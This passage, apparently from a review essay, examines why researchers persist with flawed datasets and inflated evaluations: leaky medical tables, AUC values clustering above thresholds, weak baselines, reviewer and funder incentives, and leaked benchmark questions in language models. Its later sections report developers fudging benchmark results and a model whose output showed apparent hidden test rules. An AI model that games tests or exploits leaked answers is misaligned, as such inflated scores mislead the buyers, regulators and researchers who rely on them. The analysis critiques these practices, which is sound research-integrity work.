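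Gibson has less sympathy for users of the stroke and diabetes tables, because he thinks basic checks would have exposed the problems at once. Counting duplicate rows takes one line of code. But people run such checks when they have a reason to be suspicious. With 86 reviews and over a hundred papers, the tables looked established, and each new user could assume that someone had already checked.

Smut Clyde, a pseudonymous blogger, suspects that many of these papers come from paper mills, businesses that produce articles for sale. The evidence includes irrelevant references and contradictory descriptions of the data within a single paper. If a paper did come from a mill, there may have been no analysis at all, and it makes no sense to ask whether its authors chose the dataset out of ignorance or to get a better score. Nobody has counted how many of the 125 papers this applies to, and sloppy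 but genuine researchers also make such mistakes. The possibility is still a reason not to treat every use of a bad dataset as a research team's decision.

### Cost and the lack of better data

Collecting medical data takes years, staff and patients' consent, while anyone can download a Kaggle table in a minute. Gibson told The Medical Republic that ready-made data speeds up research dramatically, which he sees as one reason the tables are popular. His view fits the counts in *The most efficient machine learning algorithms in stroke prediction*, a systematic review that lists ten articles with data from Kaggle, three with electronic health records and two with disease registries. The ten Kaggle articles may not all have used the same table.

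The same list shows that real stroke data exists. So does the July preprint, whose introduction discusses a study by Lolak and colleagues of 275,247 high-risk patients, 9,659 of whom had a stroke. The Kaggle table has 249 strokes. But knowing about a large hospital study doesn't give outsiders access to its records, and a small team without a hospital partner may have had to choose between the Kaggle table and no study.

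In other fields, better data is scarce for everyone. Arp and colleagues write that in many areas of security it is extremely difficult, and sometimes impossible, to sample from the true distribution, meaning the mix of harmless and malicious cases a detector would face in use. They advise researchers to build several imperfect datasets, analyse each one separately, and discuss the limits openly. Heartbeat researchers have a milder version of the problem. According to Silva and colleagues, MIT-BIH is the only one of the databases AAMI recommends that contains all five classes of beat, so a team that wants all five has to use recordings from the 1970s.

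The lack of alternatives can explain why teams return to MIT-BIH, but not why they shuffle its beats. The clean split uses the same recordings, so it doesn't require another database. The small number of patients doesn't explain the shuffling either, since the clean and flawed tests both draw on the same patients. The stroke table is different because the flaw is in the data itself, and no way of splitting it will help.

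A shortage of data also doesn't explain what many teams claimed. A team without real patient data can develop a method on a doubtful table, tell readers that the table is doubtful, and make no recommendations for patients. One of the papers on the Kaggle tables acknowledged that the data's origin was unknown but made clinical recommendations anyway. Most of the 125 papers recommended practical use, so poor access to data can be at most part of the explanation. The security papers could likewise have disclosed in a paragraph that their data was unrepresentative.

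### How to tell incentive from ignorance

The explanations make different predictions about a team that has just learned of a flaw.

| Explanation | What the team should do once it knows |
|---|---|
| Ignorance | Switch, or correct its claims |
| Cost | Switch if somebody supplies the clean data and the rerun baselines |
| No better data | Keep the dataset, but disclose the flaw and claim less |
| Disagreement | Keep the dataset and argue that the criticism is wrong |
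| Reward for the score | Keep the flawed test even if the clean one is free, unless the clean one raises its score |

By this standard, the Kaggle case provides some evidence that ignorance is not the whole explanation. The author who cited 25 other papers had just read the criticism. If Retraction Watch is right about where the July preprint's figure came from, its researchers had at least seen the critique, though they could have copied the number without reading the rest. But neither example separates the reward for a high score from other motives. The author on PubPeer was defending a published paper against retraction and would have had the same reason to defend it if its scores had been low.

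Heartbeat classification comes closer to a fair test. The clean split is free, has been public for two decades, and lowers scores a great deal, but we lack evidence about which teams knew of it. Silva and colleagues have already done much of the work needed to find out. They mapped the citations among the 122 articles and the 2004 paper by de Chazal and colleagues, and marked which articles kept patients separate. Someone could use this network to count the articles that cite the 2004 paper but still shuffle the beats. A citation doesn't prove that a team read the paper, but ignorance would be a much weaker excuse for teams that cited it than for teams that never mentioned it.

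CIC-IDS2017 would then be a useful comparison, because its correction is also free but hardly changes scores under a random split. If teams keep using flawed tests because they score higher on them, the corrected network data should have spread faster than the heartbeat split did in the same time after release. If teams mostly don't hear about corrections, the two should have spread at similar rates. Testing this would require counting how many papers used the original data and how many used the corrected release each year.

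An experiment would be more convincing than either count. Researchers could take 300 preprints that use a flawed dataset and randomly divide them into three groups of 100. They would leave the first 100 teams alone, tell the next 100 about the flaw, and send the last 100 the same message with a clean split and rerun baselines. They would then check the published versions to see how many teams had switched. If 5, 35 and 60 teams switched (these numbers are invented), telling teams about the flaw would have raised the switching rate by 30 percentage points, and saving them the work of making the split and rerunning the baselines would have raised it by another 25.

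Forty teams in the last group would still be using the flawed test, despite knowing about the flaw and having a free replacement. The experimenters could run those teams' methods on the clean split. If most of these teams' scores would fall further than their rivals', they probably kept the flawed test to protect their scores. If their scores would fall no further than those of the teams that switched, disagreement or lack of interest would be a more likely reason.

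## How peer review and publication favour higher scores

Authors decide which results to report, reviewers and editors decide which papers to accept, and newcomers decide whose methods to copy. Pressure on any of these decisions could help a test that inflates scores become standard and keep a flawed dataset in use. There is good evidence that authors favour high scores, but little direct evidence that reviewers punish low ones. The evidence that copying contributes comes mostly from theoretical models.

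### AUCs just above round numbers

Medical papers often grade a model by its AUC. On one published scale, 0.7 to 0.8 is acceptable, 0.8 to 0.9 is excellent and anything higher is outstanding. Other scales use different words for the same cut-offs, and the cut-offs have no scientific basis. Still, an author with an AUC of 0.79 has a reason to look for another 0.02, because it would move the model from acceptable to excellent on the first scale.

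White, Parsons and colleagues (2023), in *Evidence of questionable research practices in clinical prediction models*, looked for signs that authors do this. The team included Barnett, the statistician who later criticised the Kaggle tables. They used a program to search more than 19 million abstracts from PubMed, a large database of medical research, and found 306,888 AUC values in 96,986 of them. About 30% of the values were limits of confidence intervals, so the main analysis used the other 214,000 or so. They also left out values with only one decimal place, such as 0.8, because ordinary rounding would make these cluster at the thresholds.

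If every author analysed the data once and reported the result, the distribution should be smooth, because nothing about diseases or models makes 0.81 more natural than 0.79. Nobody knows its exact shape, so the team estimated it by sorting the values into bins 0.01 wide and fitting a smooth curve to the counts. The curve was just flexible enough to follow the broad rise and fall of the distribution, but not a sudden step. They then subtracted the curve from the actual count in each bin. For example, if the curve predicted 5,000 values on either side of 0.80, and the real counts were 4,500 just below and 5,600 just above (these numbers are invented), there would be a shortfall of 500 below 0.80 and an excess of 600 above it.

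White and colleagues found clearly more AUC values than expected just above 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, and fewer than expected just below, a discrepancy involving thousands of values. The pattern remained when they kept only the highest AUC from each abstract. The limits of the confidence intervals were generally distributed more smoothly, which fits the idea that authors try to get the main AUC figure past a threshold.

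The test can't identify which papers are responsible or what their authors did. White and colleagues list possible methods, including choosing among datasets, removing cases that are hard to fit, picking the best random seed, and testing a model on its own training data. They add that some researchers do these things believing them to be standard practice.

The test also misses any inflation that affects a whole field equally. If a leaky split added 0.1 to every AUC, the distribution would shift to the right but stay smooth. A record-wise split raised scores on the Parkinson's voice data by 0.2, far more than a paper needs to get from 0.79 to 0.81. So the study is good evidence that high scores influence what authors report, but it can't show how often they choose a flawed dataset to get a high score.

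Journals could produce the same jump on their own by accepting papers with an AUC of 0.81 and rejecting those with 0.79. To check this, White and colleagues repeated the analysis on papers in *PLOS ONE*, which welcomes negative results and doesn't select papers for novelty or impact. The pattern was similar, with many more values just above 0.8 than just below. *PLOS ONE* has no policy reason to reject a paper with an AUC of 0.79, so the sorting probably happened before the papers reached the journal.

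That points to authors more than journals, but doesn't show what the authors did. Some may have reanalysed their data until the AUC passed the threshold, while others may never have written up the weaker model. Some may also have written the paper for a more selective journal and sent it to *PLOS ONE* after a rejection. They could then have been aiming for the score they thought the first journal expected, even if *PLOS ONE* would have accepted a lower one.

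### Weak baselines for fluid equations

Authors can also make a method look better by comparing it with a weak competitor, or baseline. *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning* (McGreivy and Hakim, 2024) examines this practice in research on the equations that describe moving fluids. Engineers solve these equations with standard numerical programs, and machine learning researchers hope to train neural networks that solve them faster. Researchers choosing a baseline face a similar choice to those choosing a dataset, because a fairer comparison usually makes the new method look worse.

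A standard program can run faster if it works on a coarser grid and gives a less accurate answer. McGreivy and Hakim therefore count a comparison as fair only if both methods have equal accuracy or equal running time, and the standard program is efficient for the problem. They found 82 articles that compared the speed of machine learning and standard programs or the computation needed, and 76 of these claimed that machine learning did better. By their rules, 60 of the 76 (79%) used a weak baseline, 14 were fair and 2 were doubtful.

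They then repeated ten of the comparisons with a stronger baseline, which beat the machine learning method in seven. One claimed speed-up of 1,000 times fell to 7 times. Another method, claimed to be up to 1,000 times faster, was 10 times slower.

McGreivy and Hakim attribute part of this to ignorance. Many machine learning researchers lack the expertise to choose an efficient program for a given equation, and even specialists find it difficult. But three of the articles used a weaker baseline in the abstract, which is the part most people read, and a stronger one in the results or appendix. Ignorance is a poor explanation for these, because the researchers had the fairer figure and still put the more flattering one in the abstract.

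Negative results were also rare. In a random sample from the wider field, 232 abstracts mentioned positive or negative experimental results. Of these, 220 mentioned only positive results, 12 mentioned both, and none mentioned only negative ones.

McGreivy and Hakim tested whether authors were leaving out unfavourable results by comparing the 76 articles with a random sample of 60 about physics-informed neural networks, which researchers already know are slower than standard programs at this task. The abstracts of 80% of the 76 articles mentioned relative speed or the amount of computation needed, compared with only 8% of the 60. Only 7 of the 60 mentioned either one anywhere in the article.

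This contrast is weaker than it looks, because McGreivy and Hakim selected the 76 articles for comparing speed or the computation required. Of the seven articles on physics-informed networks that made such a comparison, five (71%) put it in the abstract, which is not far from 80%. The 53 articles with no comparison at all are stronger evidence. Some of these researchers may have cared about something other than speed, but a newcomer who read only their papers would not learn that the method is slow.

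Huang, Wang and colleagues returned to the subject in *Classical, Machine Learning, and Hybrid Solvers for Partial Differential Equations* (October 2026). They graded individual claims about three methods rather than repeating the count, so it's unclear whether baselines have improved. Claims about speed, generalisation, efficiency or structure did worst, while claims of accuracy on data like the training data held up in at least some cases for each method. The original paper on one method, the Fourier neural operator, described an application in which the network answered each query 440 times faster, but the gain over the whole job was about 1.5 times.

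Huang and colleagues reran a second method with its original code and got errors 1.8 to 40 times larger than the published ones on every non-trivial problem. But published errors aren't always too low. The team's own version of an experiment with the Fourier neural operator had smaller errors than the original paper reported.

The choice of benchmark can decide which method wins. In published results, the Fourier neural operator beat a rival network, U-Net, on every task in one collection of benchmarks, 43% of the tasks in a second and 20% in a third. An author who wanted the Fourier neural operator to win could report only the first collection without misstating any result.

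*Questionable Practices in Machine Learning* (Leech, Vazquez and colleagues, 2024) lists 44 practices, including "benchmark hacking", picking weak baselines, leaving out negative results, and using benchmarks known to be full of errors. Leech and colleagues think one cause is that the people who design a method also test it and declare it the state of the art. They don't estimate how common any of the practices are.

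### Claims to be the state of the art

At major AI conferences, the abstracts of often more than 30% of papers claim state-of-the-art performance. That figure comes from Oh (2026), in *Position*, a paper from May 2026 on how much evidence such claims need. Many benchmarks combine several tasks, and researchers usually rank models by their average score. Oh took ten public rankings, covering language, images, video, speech, tables and time series, and compared every pair among the top 20 models (14 in two of the rankings). For each pair, three checks tested whether the model with the better average was better in other ways:

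- Size: is the average lead more than a fifth of the standard deviation of the leads on individual tasks?
- Consistency: does the model win on more than 60% of the tasks?
- Stability: would someone have to remove more than 20% of the tasks to reverse the order?

Suppose model A beats model B by 12 points on one of ten tasks and loses by 1 point on each of the other nine. A ranks first because its average score is 0.3 points higher. But it fails all three checks, because the standard deviation of the score differences is about 4.1 points, A wins only 10% of the tasks, and removing the one task it wins puts B ahead.

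Across all ten rankings, 891 of 1,702 pairs (52%) failed at least one check. The share ranged from 39% on MMLU to 75% on a set of time-series forecasts. The forecasts' 75% failure rate was for average squared error, which gives extra weight to a few large misses. With the same models and datasets, the rate was 62% for average absolute error.

A claim that fails a check can still be true. A buyer who wants one model for many tasks may reasonably care about the average, and in most of these pairs neither model ranked first. Oh also examined public rankings, not what authors wrote about them. Even so, the results show that a small lead often depends on a few tasks, so an author who can choose the tasks has a good chance of finding a set that puts the new method first.

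Oh blames the persistence of these claims partly on publication, arguing that authors who describe their results cautiously are at a disadvantage and that reviewers routinely ask for comparisons with the state of the art, however modest a paper's claims are. Oh did not measure how reviewers respond to cautious papers. If the argument is right, these requests further disadvantage the first team to use a clean test.

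But a request for another comparison can also improve a paper. Someone should have asked for stronger baselines in those 60 articles on fluid equations. Oh wants reviewers to ask whether the evidence supports the paper's claims. That standard would justify asking for a stronger baseline, but not demanding that a paper beat every earlier method.

### Do reviewers reject lower scores?

There is little direct evidence that a lower score reduces a paper's chance of acceptance. The clearest testimony comes from people who run language-processing conferences for the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL). According to ACL 2021's *Reviewing Advice*, some reviewers at earlier conferences gave low ratings to any system that fell short of the state of the art (SOTA). *Program Chairs' Report on Peer Review at ACL 2023* (Rogers, Karpinska and colleagues, 2023) describes training material that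 still included "Reject if not SOTA" in a list of 14 bad reviewing habits.

ACL Rolling Review, which handles submissions for these conferences, gives reviewers the same warning in its current guidelines. It tells them that such results are "neither necessary nor sufficient for a scientific contribution", and that negative results are worth publishing. The organisers presumably keep repeating this advice because reviewers keep ignoring it, but the guidelines don't show how many papers this has harmed.

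Purkayastha, Li and colleagues (2025), in *LazyReview A Dataset for Uncovering Lazy Thinking in NLP Peer Reviews*, tried to measure how common different bad reviewing habits are. Experts labelled 500 passages from reviews that ACL Rolling Review collected in 2022. The most common problem was asking for extra experiments without a good reason, followed by complaints about novelty and about the paper's English. Failing to beat the state of the art was not among the top three complaints. But the guidelines already warned against that objection in 2022, so some reviewers may have held it against a paper without writing it down.

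Language models used as reviewers may bring back the objection that a paper doesn't clearly beat the best existing methods. *Evaluating the Impact of Reviewer Guideline Design on LLM-Based Automated Peer Review* (2026) studies such reviewers, and its guidelines include a question about this. They also include a warning about measures that seem chosen to favour the new method, so a model that followed the guidelines closely might catch some inflated scores too.

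The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine learning conference, publishes its reviews even for rejected papers. In *Insights from the ICLR Peer Review and Rebuttal Process*, Kargaran, Nikeghbal and colleagues (2025) used a language model to label the strengths and weaknesses that reviewers mentioned in a sample of 4,000 papers from 2024 and 2025. The best predictor of reviewers' ratings was weak novelty, followed by weak experiments, often because the baselines were too few or too weak. Praise for the results, such as substantial gains, was a weaker predictor. Complaints about the results, such as marginal gains, were not among the top predictors.

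Reviewers at this conference seem to care more about a new idea and a fair comparison than about the size of the gain, which is mildly encouraging for a team with a lower score on a cleaner test. But the evidence is only correlational, and a reviewer who already dislikes a paper may look for faults. The labels also predicted ratings only modestly better than review length did. And if a clean test has no published scores to compare against, reviewers could mark down a paper that uses it for having too few baselines.

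*What Drives Paper Acceptance?* (Jung, Pyeon and colleagues, 2025) analysed 28,358 ICLR submissions from 2017 to 2025. Its ten research questions cover such things as the timing of a submission, authors' replies to reviewers and the quality of the English, but not the performance that a paper reports. Borderline papers were accepted 35.4% of the time when the reviewers' comments were mostly positive and 18.8% of the time when they were mostly negative. Low reported performance could hurt these papers' chances if it prompts even a few more negative comments, but nobody has shown that it does.

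Researchers could measure how much reviewers penalise switching to the clean test by sending them the same manuscript in two versions, one reporting 93% on the flawed test and the other reporting 81% on the clean test with a paragraph explaining the difference. The gap between the ratings would show the size of the penalty. Until someone does this, the best guess is that the penalty may be small, since the two heartbeat papers that reported both figures were still published.

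### How a flawed test can spread without intent

Even a small advantage in peer review can change a field if newcomers learn their methods from published papers. Paul Smaldino and Richard McElreath presented the best-known version of this argument in a 2016 model. As Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?*, selection by publication can spread weaker research practices even without deliberate misconduct. As in natural selection, methods vary between teams, some lead to more publications, and new teams copy the published ones.

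Suppose half of the 100 papers submitted in a field use a flawed test. Reviewers accept 60% of those 50 papers because their scores look better, but only 30% of the other 50. They accept 30 papers with the flawed test and 15 without it, so 67% of published papers use the flawed test. If the next 100 submissions copy the published mix, about 67 use the flawed test and 33 don't. At the same acceptance rates, reviewers accept about 40 and 10 of them, so the flawed test's share of newly published papers rises to 80%.

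| Round | Flawed test, share of submissions | Flawed test, share of published papers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 67% |
| 2 | 67% | 80% |
| 3 | 80% | 89% |
| 4 | 89% | 94% |

Each team in this example uses the test it learned, and many may not know that another exists. None changes its test to get a better score. This makes it harder to separate incentives from ignorance, because individual teams may use the flawed test out of ignorance, while the reward for high scores explains why they learned that test.

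How fast the flawed test spreads depends on the ratio of the two acceptance rates. At 60% and 30%, the ratio of flawed to clean papers doubles each round. If reviewers accepted 33% of flawed papers and 30% of clean ones, the ratio would grow by only 10% per round, and the flawed test would take 15 rounds to reach 80% of published papers.

Suppose that, in each round, 10% of the newcomers who would have copied the flawed test hear about the problem and use the clean one instead. If reviewers accept 60% of papers that use the flawed test and 30% of those that use the clean one, the flawed test still settles at 80% of submissions and 89% of published papers. If the rates are 33% and 30%, the flawed test eventually dies out. The same amount of education can therefore succeed or fail depending on how strongly reviewers favour high scores, which nobody has measured.

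There is some evidence that researchers copy earlier papers, since users of the Kaggle stroke table defended it by pointing to previous papers that had used it. The articles on fluid equations offer weaker evidence. In McGreivy and Hakim's list, 13 of the 14 articles with more than 100 citations used a weak baseline (93%), compared with 47 of the other 62 (76%). With so few articles, this difference could be due to chance, and citing a paper doesn't mean copying its method. But a newcomer who started with the 14 most cited articles would have found only one fair comparison.

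### When reviewers adapt as well

Liu and colleagues published a model in November 2026 in which reviewers change their behaviour, unlike in the copying example. Authors choose between work designed to get accepted and exploratory work, which is riskier but may contribute more. Reviewers choose between careful assessment and quick assessment, which relies on signs of quality that take little effort to check. Liu and colleagues were mainly concerned with papers and reviews written by AI, but the model also fits the choice of a test. A record score is one such sign, while checking how a team split its data takes time.

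Let x be the share of authors who write for acceptance and y the share of reviews that are quick. With the illustrative numbers that Liu and colleagues chose, the two advantages are:

author's gain from writing for acceptance = −0.1 + 0.4y

reviewer's gain from a quick review = −0.2 + 0.4x

The formula for the author's gain combines effort and acceptance rates. If an accepted paper is worth 1, the effort is 0.1 for work designed for acceptance and 0.2 for exploratory work. Careful reviewers accept 45% of work designed for acceptance and 65% of exploratory work, while quick reviewers accept 65% and 45%. Writing for acceptance therefore benefits authors more once over a quarter of reviews are quick. Reviewers gain more from quick reviewing as more authors write for acceptance, because these papers take less effort to produce and add to the reviewers' workload. Quick reviewing benefits reviewers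 more once over half of authors write for acceptance.

This gives two stable outcomes. If nearly everyone is careful, exploratory work gets accepted and reviewers have time to check it. If nearly everyone takes the easier option, neither researchers nor reviewers gain by changing alone. The field accepts just as many papers in the second outcome, but their total scientific value is 40% lower, because Liu and colleagues assumed that an accepted easier paper is worth 0.6 times as much as an exploratory one.

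Like the tipping-point model for switching tests, this model has two stable outcomes. In the earlier model, reviewers' attitudes followed the share of teams on the clean test, but here reviewers have their own reasons not to change. Suppose 40% of authors write for acceptance and 80% of reviews are quick. Reviewers then gain by becoming more careful, while authors gain by writing for acceptance, so the outcome depends on which group changes faster. A campaign that persuades some authors to use a clean test could fail because their reviewers still judge papers by the headline score.

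Liu and colleagues also tested what happens if authors can produce twice as many papers when they write for acceptance. Exploratory work is then no longer the better choice even if every reviewer is careful, because two easy papers bring an expected gain of 0.70, compared with 0.45 for one exploratory paper. Similarly, a team that can finish two studies on a flawed dataset downloaded from Kaggle in the time it takes to collect data for one may gain more by doing so, even if reviewers judge those studies more strictly.

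Heavy workloads plausibly lead to quick reviewing. ICLR submissions rose from 490 in 2017 (Jung et al.) to 19,525 in 2026 (Liu et al.), and Purkayastha and colleagues also see heavy workloads as a reason why reviewers fall back on simple rules. But Liu and colleagues did not estimate the numbers in their model from any real conference, and their result depends on authors and reviewers reinforcing each other's behaviour. When they removed the effect of authors on reviewers, both of the starting points they tested ended with careful review.

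## How funders, companies and buyers reward scores

The money for a project can depend on a benchmark score before a reviewer reads the paper. Funders use scores to judge progress, and companies use them to sell products to customers who often can't run their own tests. There is much less evidence that these incentives lead teams to choose flawed datasets.

### Why funders wanted benchmarks

In 1966, Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert, two leading AI researchers with DARPA funding, asked a group of students to build a large part of a visual system in one summer. AI researchers made many such promises and fell far short of them. Freiesleben and Zezulka recount that after years of disappointment and budget cuts, DARPA's staff had no good way to tell whether any of the problems were closer to being solved.

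In the mid-1980s, Charles Wayne, a DARPA programme manager, proposed stricter testing as a way to restart funding. According to *Datasets*, he had the US standards institute, now called NIST, prepare shared recordings for a speech programme that began in 1986, and judged success by how well systems recognised the speech in them. In *A Snapshot of Two DARPA Speech and Natural Language Programs*, Wayne wrote that the agency's work in this area emphasised "objective performance evaluation".

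Gururaja, Bertsch and colleagues (2023) interviewed 26 language-processing researchers for *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past*, and the older ones remembered DARPA grants that required no particular results. Researchers presented small demonstrations, which counted as successes if no machine had done such a thing before. Shared tests let funders compare groups and follow their error rates from year to year. In *A survey of 25 years of evaluation*, Church and Hestness (2019) say they believe that only programmes with such tests could have got American funding at the time.

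Shared tests also changed how people worked. Researchers who had objected to two official tests a year were soon testing themselves every hour, according to a tribute to Wayne that *Datasets* quotes. Quick feedback speeds up research, but it also makes it easy to pick a version of a system that scored well by luck. An official test on new recordings would expose that luck, but a team doesn't get that check when it tests itself on a public dataset.

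The shared data could also be unrepresentative. TIMIT, which came out of the 1986 programme, contains ten sentences from each of 630 people, most of them Texas Instruments employees. About 70% of the speakers are men and 92% are white. A funder who grades systems on TIMIT rewards accuracy on voices like these.

Church and Hestness would rather decide by testing than defer to the best-paid person in the room, but they warn that testing can turn into "mindless metrics". Few language-processing papers had an evaluation section in the early 1990s, but almost all did ten years later. They fear that publication now depends on little besides numbers.

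### How a score can affect a grant

One researcher whom Gururaja and colleagues interviewed linked the change in grants to Anthony Tether, who became DARPA's director in 2001. Earlier grants had supported "crazy" ideas that might lead to a breakthrough, but under Tether the agency wanted the same measurements every year. Some interviewees regretted that ideas with poor early scores then went unfunded, which they thought had held back neural networks until about 2011. Others were glad that testing had moved the field away from elegant methods that performed badly.

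These accounts are from memory, and the point about Tether comes from one person. They are reasonable evidence that DARPA tied money to scores, but none of them describes a team that kept using a dataset it knew was flawed.

A grant could discourage a team from correcting its evaluation. Suppose a team promises 90% accuracy on a named dataset by the end of a project's second year. It reaches 91%, then discovers that the training and test sets share patients, and gets 79% on a clean split. The model hasn't changed, but the team has missed its target and has to explain this to the people who decide on renewal. A team that includes the lower score in a proposal for a new grant is also at a disadvantage, because a rival may report the inflated one.

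It is unclear how often this happens. Funding can also reward finding flaws, since a team that finds a serious one has a good argument for a grant to build a better dataset. The experiment with two versions of a manuscript would work equally well with two versions of a grant proposal.

Hiring probably adds indirect pressure, because a committee that counts publications rewards whatever journals and conferences accept. Some interviewees thought the pressure to publish keeps junior researchers close to current methods, since unusual work takes more time at the start. One said that a typical paper has to aim for "another 2%" and the bold entry in the results table. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) quotes a similar argument by Koch and Peterson that if only record accuracy earns a prestigious publication, the safest choice is to make small improvements to proven methods.

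Switching to a clean test is presumably risky for the same reasons. But interviewees often regarded chasing scores as low-status work, and one was happy to leave it to graduate students. If career pressure matters, junior researchers should be slower to switch than colleagues with permanent jobs. Someone could check this in the 122 heartbeat articles by comparing the career stages of authors who did and didn't keep patients separate.

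### What buyers can check

Benchmarks began as a way to help buyers choose computer hardware. *More than Marketing?* (2024) cites an account of that market in which public bodies had to compare sellers fairly and thoroughly, while private firms might settle for cheaper, less rigorous tests. A seller has little reason to pay for a stricter test if its customers don't ask for one.

A seller's reported score can be much higher than the score a customer gets. Epic, a large American supplier of health-record software, reported AUCs of 0.76 to 0.83 for its model that warns hospitals of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Wong and colleagues (2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan and got an AUC of 0.63 (*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*). At the alarm threshold they used,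 the model missed 67% of the patients with sepsis and still raised an alarm in 18% of all stays.

Epic disputed the study but released a revised model in 2022 and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients' data before using it. The original model had used antibiotic orders to predict sepsis, although doctors who order antibiotics usually already suspect an infection. This is the same kind of data leakage as predicting high blood pressure from blood-pressure drugs. Hundreds of hospitals had used the model, probably in large part because it came with software they already had, so the case is better evidence that buyers can be misled than that they chose the model for its high AUC.

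Branford and Kraft (2026) point out in *The Benchmark Trap* that the EU's AI Act sets requirements for the accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity of high-risk systems, so test results can affect whether a product reaches the market. Whether this favours inflated scores depends on who picks the test. A company that picks its own has a reason to choose an easy one. If the regulator instead required a medical product to be tested on new patients from another hospital, a high score on a flawed test would not help the company get approval.

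### Leaked test questions in language models

Developers of language models compete on public rankings, and *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* cites evidence that a model's rank correlates with its commercial adoption. Better models would probably sell better even without rankings, so the correlation doesn't show how much a higher score is worth. But a customer choosing between two similar models may well pick the one with the higher score, which would give leaked test questions commercial value, as the contamination game assumes.

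Developers can also exploit rankings without a leak. Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, said in an interview that the results for the company's Llama 4 models "were fudged a little bit". According to Branford and Kraft, he said the team had used different models for different benchmarks to get better results.

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, November 2026) has the best recent measurements of leaks. The researchers tested four public base models, which are language models that have not yet been trained to be assistants. They gave each model a few solved examples and a test question, then let it keep writing after its answer. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base often continued with the next questions in the test set, in order and with the correct answers, although none of these were in its input. It also reproduced a programmer's misspelling, "examble".

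Qin and colleagues counted a question as leaked only if the model reproduced the whole question, any answer options and the reference answer. Their Anti-Hack score marks every leaked question as wrong. The table shows the share of questions that leaked in four of the 20 benchmarks, followed by the averages across all 20.

| | ERNIE-5.5-Flash (Baidu) | MiMo-V2.5 (Xiaomi) | Hy3-preview (Tencent) | DeepSeek-V4-Flash (DeepSeek) |
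|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (programming) | 96.3% | 73.8% | 6.7% | 9.1% |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 85.4% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 80.1% | 4.4% | 5.1% | 0.8% |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 34.6% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Average score | 85.2 | 80.0 | 79.9 | 78.0 |
| Average Anti-Hack score | 68.6 | 75.0 | 78.6 | 76.5 |

ERNIE's drop from first place to last overstates the inflation, because a model may be able to answer a leaked question without having memorised it. On GSM8K, ERNIE's score falls from 91.2% to 17.2%. Since 19.9% of the questions had no detected leak, ERNIE must have got about 86% of those right (17.2 / 19.9), compared with about 92% of the leaked ones. By the formula for overlap, the inflation is 0.80 × (92 − 86), or about 5 points, but the Anti-Hack score is 74 points lower than the original. The same calculation for OpenBookQA gives about 1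 point.

These lower estimates could be too low, because the exact-match rule can easily miss questions that were in the training data. ERNIE's leak rate was 96.3% on HumanEval but only 6.1% on HumanEval+, which reuses the same problems with new reference solutions. The leak is well established, but how much it raised the score is not clear, and the new ranking doesn't prove that ERNIE is the weakest of the four. Its original lead was 5.2 points, so even modest inflation could have influenced a customer's choice.

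The leak also doesn't prove that Baidu intended to cheat. These test sets are public files, and a program that collects training text from the web can pick them up by accident. But a company that gains from the higher score has little incentive to check its training data for them.

Qin and colleagues also found signs of leaks in a finished product. Terminal-Bench 4.0 gives models tasks to carry out on a computer and checks the results with hidden tests. The output of Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese model, included apparent hidden rules while it worked on 9 of 63 tasks, compared with 1 of 63 for its predecessor. In a separate check on a music task, its output listed all four vocal ranges that the hidden test required, although the instructions mentioned none. This evidence is weaker than a word-for-word copy because an automatic judge identified the cases, and a model might produce some rules, such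 as a soprano's usual range, from general knowledge.

The way a benchmark combines its task scores affects how many of the test tasks a developer would have to train on to rank first. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* calculates this number for 4,507 models on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of 24 tasks. If the ranking uses average scores, the developer of a typical model would have to train on 13 tasks. If it uses the share of rivals that a model beats on each task, averaged across tasks, the number rises to 22. The calculation assumes that training on a task is enough to put the model first on it.

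### OpenAI and FrontierMath

OpenAI helped pay for FrontierMath, a benchmark of difficult maths problems that it then used to advertise its o3 model. Epoch AI, a research group, hired expert mathematicians to write the problems. According to Branford and Kraft, the two organisations kept OpenAI's funding quiet until OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024. OpenAI made only a verbal promise not to train on the problems.

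Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI acknowledged in January 2025 that the group should have been more open about OpenAI's role, especially with the mathematicians. Besiroglu also confirmed that OpenAI had access to a large share of the problems and solutions, but not to a set that Epoch AI was holding back for its own checks.

OpenAI had announced a score of about 25% for o3. Epoch AI tested the released version in April 2025 and measured about 10%. The two tests used different selections of problems, and OpenAI may have given its model more computing time, so the gap is not evidence that OpenAI broke its promise.

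Branford and Kraft go too far when they write that such behaviour "invalidates the very idea of AI evaluation". Access to the problems gave OpenAI an opportunity to cheat, but nobody has shown that it did. Still, outsiders could not check the December score, and the mathematicians didn't know whom they were helping. Epoch AI might not have been able to pay for the benchmark without a developer's money.

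### Why independent tests may be too few

Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, argue that the market will always produce too few good independent tests. They describe a model's score, s, as

s = q + ξ + ε / B

where q is the model's true quality, ξ is systematic error such as the effect of leaked questions, ε is random error, and B is the benchmark's validity, meaning how well its questions separate the best models. B falls as models improve, because a question that every model answers correctly can't separate them. It also falls as questions leak. To keep B high, someone has to keep paying experts to write harder questions.

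The organisation that pays gets only part of the benefit, because rivals, customers and regulators can all use the results for free. Suppose that spending I million dollars on a test is worth 10√I million to everyone together. Total benefit minus cost is highest at I = 25. If the producer receives only a fifth of the benefit, its own return is 2√I − I, which is highest at I = 1. It therefore spends 1 million when 25 million would be best for everyone. (The numbers are invented, but any share below one gives too little spending.)

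Companies also have a reason to influence which questions a benchmark includes. Esposito and Zhang conclude that the market produces too few independent tests and too many that make their creators look good.

The result assumes that producers care only about their own return, which poorly describes many academics and public institutes. Esposito and Zhang also don't estimate what share of the benefit producers receive. Their data come from micro1, a company that supplies experts for AI training and testing. Experts there earned about 15% to 25% more per hour than in their main jobs, and the premium was about 28 percentage points higher for the hardest tasks than for the easiest. These premiums support the claim that good questions are expensive, but they don't show that anyone spends too little on them. The company also has an interest in the conclusion.

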